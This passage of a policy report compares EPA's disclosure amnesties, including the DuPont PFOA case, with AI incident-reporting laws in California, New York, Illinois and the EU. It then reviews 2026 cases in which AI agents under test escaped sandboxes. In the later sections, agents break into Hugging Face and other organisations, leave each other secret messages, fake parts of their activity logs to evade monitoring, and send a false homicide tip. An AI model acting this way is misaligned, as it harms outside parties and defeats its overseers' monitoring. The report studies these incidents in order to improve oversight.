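A program like this can also delay later reports, because companies that expect another amnesty may hold back new studies until it comes. EPA called the program a one-time offer, and reports after 2013 came in at about twice the earlier rate. This suggests that companies were not waiting, though they may just have been running more tests.

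The fixed price did not reduce a company's other losses from disclosure. Suppose the old study would also cost the company $1 million in lost sales, whether the company reports it or EPA finds it. Reporting now costs about $1 million and being caught costs $2.5 million, so the company reports only if the chance of discovery is above 40 percent. If the study threatens a product worth $100 million, the chance has to be above 98 percent. A cheap amnesty therefore works best for bringing in studies that matter little to the business.

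### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont settled with EPA under the audit program in October 1996. But EPA did not learn of one of the most important findings in the company's files until 2001, when a lawyer suing DuPont sent the agency the documents.

The finding concerned PFOA, also called C8, a synthetic chemical that DuPont had used since 1951 to make Teflon-related products at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. PFOA stays in the human body for years, and the EPA associates it with developmental effects in animals. By 2005, researchers had found it in the blood of 95 percent of the Americans they tested, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*.

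In 1981, DuPont studied pregnant workers and their children and obtained the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta. In 1987, it understood that tap water in homes near one of its plants exceeded its own PFOA guideline of one part per billion, and it confirmed this in 1988 and 1991. It reported neither finding to EPA. In May 1997, EPA asked DuPont for all known toxicological information about PFOA in connection with the plant's hazardous waste permit. DuPont's reply a month later left out the 1981 blood results.

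The lawyer, Robert Bilott, represented residents in a class action over their drinking water. He sent EPA the 1981 results and the water tests on March 6, 2001. EPA filed its first complaint in July 2004. The Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organization, says in CSRwire's *EPA Fines Teflon Maker DuPont for Chemical Cover-Up* (2005) that its petition had alerted the agency to the cover-up. In September 2004, Bilott sent EPA blood results for 12 people who lived near the plant. Their blood contained between 15.7 and 128 parts per billion of PFOA, compared with an average of about 5 for Americans generally.

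DuPont then sent EPA blood results for ten more residents, along with 41 boxes of documents. EPA already had most of the documents, but it found three rat studies from 1997 that it thought DuPont should have reported.

DuPont settled all eight counts in December 2005 without admitting liability. It paid a $10.25 million penalty and agreed to spend another $6.25 million on a study of whether nine of its products break down into PFOA and on a chemistry safety program for local schools. EPA later used information from the settlement when it issued drinking water orders for the area.

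The penalty was the largest EPA had ever obtained administratively, and more than ten times its previous record under section 8(e). But it was only about 6 percent of the theoretical maximum for the 1981 blood results alone. EPA gave up the rest because it was unsure how much it could win. It believed that DuPont's silence had directly disrupted its work on the risks of PFOA, which would justify the full penalty for every day DuPont failed to report. DuPont was ready to argue that the results only confirmed what it had already reported about animals. It could also argue that a five-year time limit excluded most of those days, or even the whole claim. The table shows how much these two arguments could change the penalty. The second-to-last row combines them, and the last row assumes the time limit excluded the whole claim.

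| If the judge decided that | Penalty for the 1981 results |
|---|---|
| DuPont owed the full daily penalty from 1981 to 2001 | $183.8 million |
| It owed the full penalty, but only for days within the time limit | $16.6 million |
| It owed the reduced penalty from 1981 to 2001 | $6.1 million |
| It owed the reduced penalty, only for days within the time limit | About $550,000 |
| The time limit barred the whole claim | Nothing |

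No judge had ever imposed the full daily maximum under section 8(e). A company's lawyers know how such cases end, so a penalty that looks enormous in the statute may mean much less to them.

The audit program weakened EPA's case over the drinking water. During the program, EPA suspended its guidance on reporting contamination to write a clearer version, which it didn't finish until 2003. DuPont claimed that the program's documents excused it from reporting contamination in the meantime. The judge said she was having "great difficulty making sense" of how the documents fitted together. EPA feared it might recover nothing for the water tests, and agreed to count penalties only from 1992 to 1996. A safe harbor with unclear limits can therefore protect companies that the regulator never meant to cover.

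DuPont earned about $2 billion in 2005, so the whole $16.5 million settlement equaled roughly three days' profit. The delay also lowered the effective cost. At 7 percent interest, a company could have covered a $10.25 million penalty in 2005 by setting aside about $2 million in 1981. Nakayama wrote that the penalty far exceeded DuPont's economic benefit from the violations, but he was using EPA's method for reporting duties, which probably measures what a company saves by not filing a report. If so, it leaves out what DuPont earned from PFOA in the 20 years when EPA lacked the blood results.

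Fear of a fine is a poor explanation for DuPont's silence. The company could have reported the results on time in 1981 and paid nothing, or reported them later in the audit program for at most $15,000. It may have believed that the results were not reportable, as its legal arguments suggest. Or it may have worried about what regulators, workers and neighbors would do once they knew, and waiving EPA's penalties would not have removed that worry.

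EPA believed the case made other companies more candid. Nakayama reported a "significant increase" in section 8(e) reports and other useful information after the 2004 complaint. He gave no figures, and EPA had issued new reporting guidance a year before the complaint, which might also have caused the increase.

### The Audit Policy

The 1991 program covered one reporting duty for a limited time. In December 1995, EPA adopted a permanent Audit Policy for companies that find, disclose and correct violations of environmental law in general. If a company found the violation through an audit or a sound compliance system, EPA waives the whole "gravity-based" penalty, the part that reflects the violation's seriousness. If the company found it another way, EPA reduces that part by 75 percent. In either case, EPA can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the rule.

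Suppose a factory has saved $20,000 by not maintaining a filter, and the gravity-based penalty is $100,000. If an inspector finds the violation, the factory owes $120,000. If the factory finds it through its own audit and discloses it, the factory owes $20,000. If an employee finds it by chance and the factory discloses it, the factory owes $45,000. The $25,000 difference rewards the factory for auditing, which partly offsets the incentive not to look. Taking back the $20,000 also follows Arlen's advice that companies should not keep the profits of violations they report.

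Even so, the factory saves money by disclosing only if it has a realistic chance of being caught. That chance must be above one in six for what the audit found and above three in eight for what the employee found. If inspectors rarely visit, the factory does better to say nothing, even with a complete waiver of the gravity-based penalty. EPA (1995) offered to waive its "stiff sanctions" in the same document that described them as a strong incentive for responsible behavior.

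In fiscal year 1998, at least 200 companies used the policy to disclose possible violations at 950 facilities, according to EPA. Stoner (1999), then an official in the agency's enforcement office, describes how EPA worked the policy into its enforcement initiatives.

EPA also kept using capped audits in individual cases. In 1998 it charged Hewlett-Packard with several violations of TSCA, including failure to give notice of a new chemical. The company paid $112,750 and agreed to audit its other facilities, with a fixed penalty for each type of violation and a limit of $600,000. After the audit, the company disclosed enough violations to reach the limit, according to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*.

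### Whether enforcement makes companies less candid

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested this on a larger scale, using records of which facilities disclosed violations under the Audit Policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and also if they were immune from prosecution for what they disclosed.

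Recently punished facilities did not disclose less, which suggests that punishment does more than suppress candor. Companies did respond to immunity for what they reported, which supports part of the claim that punishment discourages disclosure. But enforcement against a facility also reminds its managers that silence is risky. The disclosure result fits the inequality at the start of this report. A regulator that stopped inspecting to win companies' trust would remove that reminder.

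However, regulators do not inspect facilities at random. They may concentrate on those with the most violations, which have more to disclose. An inspection can also show a manager problems she did not know about, so she discloses more whether or not she fears a penalty. Researchers could separate these explanations by assigning extra inspections by lottery and comparing disclosures afterwards.

A company might disclose a few minor violations to look cooperative while it hides worse ones. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators shifted enforcement away from facilities that had disclosed violations, and that those facilities went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. The environmental improvement matters because fewer inspections alone can make a facility's violation record look cleaner. The results suggest that regulators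 were right, on average, to trust companies that reported themselves, though some companies may still have disclosed violations to get fewer inspections.

Trusting companies to police themselves seems to have worked best where regulators kept monitoring them. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that had promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators heavily monitored them and their competitors. They were also more likely to if they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions, so a threat may get a company to disclose without changing how it behaves afterwards. Facilities with poor compliance records, which regulators would most like to see police themselves, were the least likely to follow through.

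## What AI laws require developers to report and what they punish

American chemical companies must report dangerous findings to a federal agency, but AI developers have no equivalent federal duty. In September 2026, CNA, a Singaporean news broadcaster, explained that a developer that discovers alarming behavior in a test may have no clear obligation to disclose it unless it involves a data breach, affects investors or harms consumers. Public companies have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident that they judge material to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people whose personal data leaked. A developer whose AI agent breaks into someone else's server could fall outside both rules.

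Three states and the European Union have closed part of this gap. California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

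Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta has refused.

### One definition in three states

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report every "critical safety incident". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds:

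- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.

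A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

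The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same four categories. All three laws therefore leave out most near-misses. Developers don't have to report the theft of a model's weights unless somebody gets hurt. They also don't have to report the sandbox escape in this report's opening example, unless the agent also deceived its developer in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk. But an incident can involve an unreleased product, because the definition of catastrophic risk covers development and internal use. The state's form must ask whether the incident involved internal use.

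A report only has to contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and, in California and New York, whether the model was in internal use. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but does not have to. The legal researchers Arnold and Llerena (2026) object in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that officials would still not know how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long the developer took to notice, or whether it had seen similar incidents before.

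### The four regimes compared

The EU column covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, which is a tenth of the American threshold.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | 2027 or 2028 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
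| What must be reported | Critical safety incidents | Same | Same | Serious incidents; the Code includes serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Near-misses | Only deception showing materially increased catastrophic risk | Same | Same | Not on their own; the Code asks for related near-miss data in incident reports |
| Internal use | Counts; regular summaries of risk assessments also required | Same | Same | The Code covers a model's whole life, including development |
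| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Same | Same | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
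| Underlying penalty | None for the incident; up to $1 million if the developer broke its own framework | Same, rising to $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | None for the incident; fines for breaching safety duties |
| Concealment penalty, including false statements | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Same as New York | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
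| Effect of good faith or cooperation | Reasonable good-faith statements are not violations; no set discount for reporting | Same | Same | Commitments under the Code count when the Commission sets a fine |
| Protection for employees who report | Yes | None in the act itself | Yes | EU whistleblower directive, plus a promise in the Code not to retaliate |

It is unclear when Illinois's incident reporting requirement takes effect. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the date as January 1, 2028. The statute sets that date for the safety framework and audits, but its section on incident reporting gives no date, so the duty to report may begin a year earlier.

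The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, which leaves a company some room to spend weeks deciding whether an event qualifies. Illinois's 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York's deadline starts at that same point or when the developer formally determines that an incident has occurred.

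### What the fines are for

In all three states, every frontier developer has a duty to report, but only "large" developers, whose revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, can be fined for breaking it. A smaller developer that hides a critical safety incident breaks the law but can't be fined under it.

A large developer can be fined for failing to report an incident, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, not publishing or sending a required document, or not following its own framework. None of the three laws punishes the incident itself. The framework is a public document describing how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk, secures unreleased weights and manages the internal use of its models.

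A developer can be penalized for the conduct behind an incident if that conduct broke its own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that someone will check the network isolation before every hacking test, but an engineer skips the check and the agent escapes. If the escape is reportable, the Attorney General may learn from the company's own report that it broke its promise. No state has a use restriction that would keep the report out of an enforcement case, or a safe harbor for developers that report on time.

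Developers write their own frameworks, so they can reduce this risk by promising less. A developer that promises a specific check before every test faces more risk from an incident report than one that promises "appropriate safeguards". New York tries to limit this by requiring frameworks to describe the developer's measures "in detail", a phrase that California and Illinois leave out.

In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the violation and said a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in the company's framework, according to Fortune (2026). California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation.

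The fines for concealment are small compared with what disclosure may cost. This table applies the inequality from the start of this report, assuming no underlying penalty, $4 million in other losses from disclosure, and the maximum fine for a developer caught hiding an incident.

| Maximum concealment penalty | Reporting pays if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|
| $1 million (California; first violation in New York or Illinois) | 80 percent |
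| $3 million (later violations in New York or Illinois) | 57 percent |
| $10 million (first violation, New York's original version) | 29 percent |
| $30 million (later violations, New York's original version) | 12 percent |
| $300 million (EU, for a company with $10 billion in turnover) | 1.3 percent |

New York's original figures come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Cutting them by 90 percent brought the state's law closer to California's but removed much of the financial reason to report. If disclosure would cost a developer $100 million, perhaps by delaying an important product, a $1 million fine would make reporting worthwhile only if the chance of discovery were above 99 percent. Even the EU fine would require a chance above 25 percent.

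The three states exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption protects a developer that honestly underestimated a risk, but not one that failed to report an incident, even for honest reasons. Fines depend on the severity of the violation, and the laws specify no reduction for self-reporting or cooperating. The Attorneys General can still choose not to sue a developer that self-reports or cooperates, but the developer cannot rely on this as a factory can on the fixed reductions in EPA's Audit Policy.

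The AI Act is hardly clearer for developers of general-purpose models. When the Commission fines one, it has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation and any commitments the developer made under the Code. When national authorities fine other AI companies, the act also lists cooperation and whether the company reported the violation itself. It doesn't list these two factors for developers of general-purpose models, though the Commission may consider them when it decides what fine is proportionate.

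The EU's penalties for underlying failures are also broader. The AI Act requires these developers to assess and reduce systemic risks and to protect their models with adequate cybersecurity, and the Commission can fine them for intentionally or negligently failing to do either. The same cap applies to fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. A developer that reports an agent's escape to the AI Office may therefore be giving the Commission the first evidence for a much larger fine than any state could impose.

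### Who reads the report

In California, the office that receives reports is somewhat separate from the one that enforces the law. Developers submit reports confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services through a page run by its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, and only the Attorney General can sue for a fine. But the law allows both offices to share incident reports with other parts of government, so the separation gives developers little protection. In New York, the office that receives reports has to consider sending them to the Attorney General. In Illinois, the Attorney General gets every report directly. None of the AI laws provides a neutral recipient like NASA in aviation safety reporting.

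All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so a journalist or competitor cannot get them through a records request. The exemption alone does not prevent a court from ordering a developer to hand over a report in a lawsuit, as a court ordered Comair to do after the Lexington crash.

### Summaries of the risk from internal use

Fines this small work only if violations are likely to be discovered, so the parts of SB 53 that help the state find out about problems may matter more than the fines. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally. New York and Illinois have the same rule, except that the state must agree to any other schedule.

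The summaries make an incident harder to keep hidden. If a developer conceals an agent's escape in July and its September summary describes the sandbox as secure, the summary may be a false statement. Every later summary that repeats the claim may be another. After a year, the developer could face up to $5 million in fines for one unreported incident and four misleading summaries. In the example with $4 million in other losses, reporting would then become the less expensive choice at a 44 percent chance of discovery instead of 80 percent. The people who write the summaries may also need to know about the escape, which would increase the number of people who might reveal it.

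A misleading summary can break the law even if the escape was too minor to be a critical safety incident, so the states have some power to police how developers describe near-misses. But the summary has to cover only what the developer assessed, and a developer that did not connect the escape with catastrophic risk might reasonably say that it had nothing to include.

Arnold and Llerena point out that a duty to report risk assessments gives companies a reason to skip them, or do them less rigorously, unless the law sets minimum standards. Polinsky and Shavell found the same problem in product testing. SB 53 limits it by requiring developers to describe in their frameworks how they assess the risk from internal use, and to follow those frameworks. Developers therefore can't stop assessing that risk, but they can still decide how thorough the assessment is.

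California officials must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The clause that lets the state share incident reports with the federal government does not mention summaries, while New York's covers both. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing because what developers learn about unreleased models may matter most for national security. Sharing the summaries more widely would make them more useful, but it could lead developers to put less in them.

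### Employees who report

SB 53 also protects employees, which raises the chance that someone outside the company will hear of a hidden incident. Its special rules cover "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the rules do not list Cal OES or the press.

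The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law. The narrow definition of an incident therefore limits this protection too. An engineer who reports a minor escape has a strong claim to protection if the company broke its framework or lied about the risk. Otherwise, she must show reasonable grounds for thinking the danger was catastrophic. California's general whistleblower law still applies, including to employees who are not "covered".

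If a developer fires an employee who made a report and she sues, she has to show only that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The developer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway. A judge can grant temporary relief while the case continues, and has to consider whether her treatment might scare other employees into silence. If she wins, the developer may have to pay her lawyer's fees.

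Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation, and officers and directors who are not accused of wrongdoing see the reports and responses at least every quarter. This will make it hard for senior managers to claim they did not know about a reported problem.

This differs from just culture in aviation. The law protects the engineer from punishment for reporting but does not excuse her own mistake. If she misconfigured the sandbox, the company can try to prove that it would have fired her for that anyway.

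Illinois has similar protections and also lets employees report to the state's emergency management agency, but it leaves out California's special rules on the burden of proof, temporary relief and legal fees. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there have to rely on the state's general labor law.

From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such mandate in the country. Auditors may not have a financial interest in the developer, and their pay may not depend on the result. They get access to the unredacted documents they reasonably need, which could help them find a concealed incident. But they must check compliance with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, not the one on incident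 reports. They would have to look at incidents mainly because every framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, an official from the Office of Emergency Services, told a state committee that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

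Three of the four categories in the law don't apply. The categories for unauthorized access to weights and loss of control require death or injury, and nobody died or was injured. The catastrophic harm category doesn't apply because the damage was far below $1 billion or 50 serious injuries. The agents did meet two other parts of its definition, by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading their developer's control.

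Arnold and Llerena analyzed the remaining possibility, deception, in July. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by getting around its restrictions and using stolen answers, or might just have used every available means to solve the task. The exception for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to see whether the agents would attack a real company. The hardest requirement to meet was that the deception demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered a breach with limited financial damage and no injuries far removed from mass casualties, and concluded that OpenAI was arguably not required to report it.

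Later evidence strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive. In late August METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking logs looks much more like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring than finding a shortcut does. Snow spoke before METR published its report, so his assessment may not reflect this evidence. But someone would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. One could argue that agents able to hide a successful attack from their developer make a much larger attack more likely. The statute sets no minimum size for the increase and no baseline to measure it against.

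Snow's statement was an agency's view, not a court ruling. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the breach. He could seek a fine if he finds that OpenAI failed to follow its framework or made misleading statements about its safeguards, even if the company did not have to report the breach.

A definition that depends on whether a model's behavior shows greater catastrophic risk also requires the developer to judge how serious an event was before it knows whether to report it, although officials need the report partly to make that judgment themselves. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, that show advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety or security. This would produce many more reports about events that turn out to be minor, so they want to keep most of these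 reports simple and allow more time for some of them.

The Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow definition, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told the site he believes that SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. But the law's annual review covers only the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers that must comply, so the legislature would have to change the definition of an incident. New York gave its office the power to consider additional reporting requirements, so it may be able to respond sooner.

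### Why OpenAI notified European authorities

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the same breach. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident has a much lower threshold. It covers an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
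- serious harm to property or the environment

A breach with no injuries could still qualify if it seriously harmed Hugging Face's systems, or if the agents reached personal data that EU law protects. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, it was unclear soon after the breach whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

The Code of Practice fits the breach more closely. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which include cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights. A developer that follows the Code has to decide whether the breach was serious and whether its model was involved, but not whether its agents were deceptive or whether the event made a catastrophe more likely.

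The Code also requires more detail than the American laws do. A developer must describe the chain of events, the harm, the causes and its own response, and include related patterns such as near-misses. It must then update the report until the problem is solved. If OpenAI had filed only the minimum California requires, officials would have learned little more than what was in the company's public announcement.

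The notification does not prove that the AI Act required one. One of the two models was unreleased, and a company unsure whether its duty covered the event might have reported it as a precaution. Reporting carried little risk compared with a maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover, especially since Hugging Face had already made the breach public. The Commission could not yet fine developers of general-purpose models in July, but it gained that power on August 2, a few weeks after the breach. The approaching date gave OpenAI another reason to start on good terms with the AI Office.

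### Whether the EU should separate reports from liability

The legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis argues that the EU should separate incident reporting from liability. European aviation law already does this to some extent for employees, but the AI Act does not. The AI Office, which receives the reports, is part of the Commission, which imposes the fines. A report could also help people suing the developer, because the EU's new product liability directive covers software and lets courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence.

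The reply is that fines make the duty to report credible. If the EU punished neither incidents nor the failure to report them, any developer that stood to lose by disclosing an incident would be better off hiding it, unless the cover-up itself would damage its reputation. Even heavy fines may not be enough, since American chemical companies withheld studies from EPA despite facing them.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different penalties. The EU could stop using a developer's incident report as evidence of the failure behind the incident and still fine developers heavily for hiding incidents, much as Denmark did with air traffic controllers.

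Copying the arrangement for AI developers could let them profit from weak safety measures. Denmark protects a controller who made a mistake in a busy hour, whereas a developer is a company that may have saved money by testing its agents in a weak sandbox. If it escaped all penalties by reporting, it could keep the savings, an outcome Arlen warned against. A use restriction would still let the Commission build a case from other evidence, but most of the evidence about an AI incident is on the developer's own servers. Unless a victim such as Hugging Face has its own logs, the restriction might amount to immunity in practice.

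A smaller reform would be to add self-reporting to the factors that the Commission considers when it fines a developer of general-purpose models, as the AI Act already does for other AI companies. A promise to reduce fines by a specific percentage, like EPA's, would do more than this added factor to persuade a company lawyer to support self-reporting.

### Enforcement and incident counts so far

The only known enforcement activity under SB 53 is Bonta's investigation and the watchdog's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the committee that heard Snow's testimony, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her doubt is reasonable because reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer had nothing to report or withheld a report.

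The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger SB 53 either. The public learned about all three companies' incidents without the law, and OpenAI now wants California to strengthen it. A stricter reporting duty would suit a company that has already disclosed an incident because, as Arnold and Llerena note, when reporting is voluntary, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that do not.

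In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published *Trust but Verify*, a study by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues of how California should carry out SB 53. *Trust but Verify* describes the law as a way to gather evidence, in which the state trusts companies to manage risks and disclose what they find, and government bodies check their claims. It concludes that California still needs to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, and treats how officials should sort incident reports as one of the early choices that will shape the system for years. One of the study's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which will have to make that choice.

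California must publish anonymized, aggregated information about incidents each year, beginning on January 1, 2027. New York's reports begin in 2028, and Illinois's are due by January 2029. California's first report may well show no incidents, since state officials judged that the year's best-known breach fell below the threshold. A count of zero would be little evidence of how safely developers operate their models. A positive count would also be hard to interpret, because one conscientious company could account for most of it. A reader who recognized that company from the description would know which developer had been honest.

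## What happened when AI developers disclosed incidents in 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each admitted that AI models under test had broken into other organizations' computers. Anthropic also admitted that its models had sent unwanted forms to government agencies. The law did not clearly require most of these reports. Some companies came forward on their own, and others after a victim or a reporter had spoken. Anthropic found its first incidents when it searched old logs in response to OpenAI's disclosure.

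With the table, readers can separate the time a developer takes to notice an event from the time it then takes to tell the people affected. The first delay depends mostly on how well the developer monitors its tests, while the second depends more on its willingness to report.

| Case | Event | Developer noticed | Told those affected | Became public | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | July 20 | July 16, then July 21 | The victim announced the attack, and OpenAI then identified itself |
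| Anthropic and three organizations | April onward | July 24 | July 27, though one had not responded | July 30 | Volunteered, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search |
| Meta and one company | Not given | Not given | Not given | August 5 | Announced by Meta, six days after Anthropic's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | August | Before publication | September | Volunteered, after a wider search |
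| Google and three companies | May | Not given | Not given | September 18 | A newspaper asked |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 23 | OpenAI told the agency, and the prime minister told the public |
| Anthropic's visa applications | May and August | Not given | Before publication | October | Volunteered |
| Anthropic's false homicide tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 | Volunteered to the police |

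### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first public account on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face had told law enforcement but did not know which model had carried out the attack or who was running it.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking the company's internal systems during a hacking test. The agents had stored some Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible, because Hugging Face had already revoked credentials that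 the attacker had taken. OpenAI made the connection on July 20 and announced it on July 21.

By then OpenAI had little to gain from staying silent. According to the technical report it published in August, Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of one of OpenAI's servers, so Hugging Face could probably have traced the attack before long. Under the inequality at the start of this report, a company with a 90 percent chance of being found out will report if the penalty for concealment is more than a ninth of its loss from disclosure. The July 21 announcement is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if nobody else were likely to find out.

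OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, more than six weeks before the breach, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after the agents had crashed a server that supplied software packages, responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, reported a flaw to the software's maker, and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. The agents reached the internet again the next day.

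According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with the July 5 incident did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages. As with United Airlines in 1974, a warning did not reach the people who needed it, though this time they worked at the same company rather than elsewhere in the industry. A duty to report near-misses would have required someone to write up the May observations and send them to a senior person for approval. That might have led someone to connect the observations with the events of early July, even if no regulator had ever replied.

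The public learned about these warnings gradually. The July 21 announcement credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The missed warnings appeared in the technical report on August 26, and Axios covered them under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

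OpenAI also asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but only for the period from July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis could check OpenAI's account of the attack, but the events of May and June were outside its scope. A company that chooses what outsiders examine can disclose a great deal and still keep them from investigating the most embarrassing question, which in this case was why nobody had acted sooner.

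### Anthropic's search of its old logs

Anthropic began looking for similar incidents on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its hacking tests that day. It reviewed 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three organizations that its models had broken into (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

Anthropic's models had been working on exercises built by Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for AI developers. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. In one case, a model got into a real company's database. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

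On July 27, Anthropic contacted the three organizations its AI had broken into, and on July 30 it disclosed the incidents publicly. The two organizations it had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* treated the incidents as raising questions about liability and disclosure standards.

Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of voluntary candor than OpenAI's announcement, because the victims would probably never have traced the attacks to Anthropic. But the risk of discovery was higher than it had been in June, because Irregular's staff knew about the incidents by July 27 and OpenAI's announcement had given journalists a reason to ask every other developer about similar incidents.

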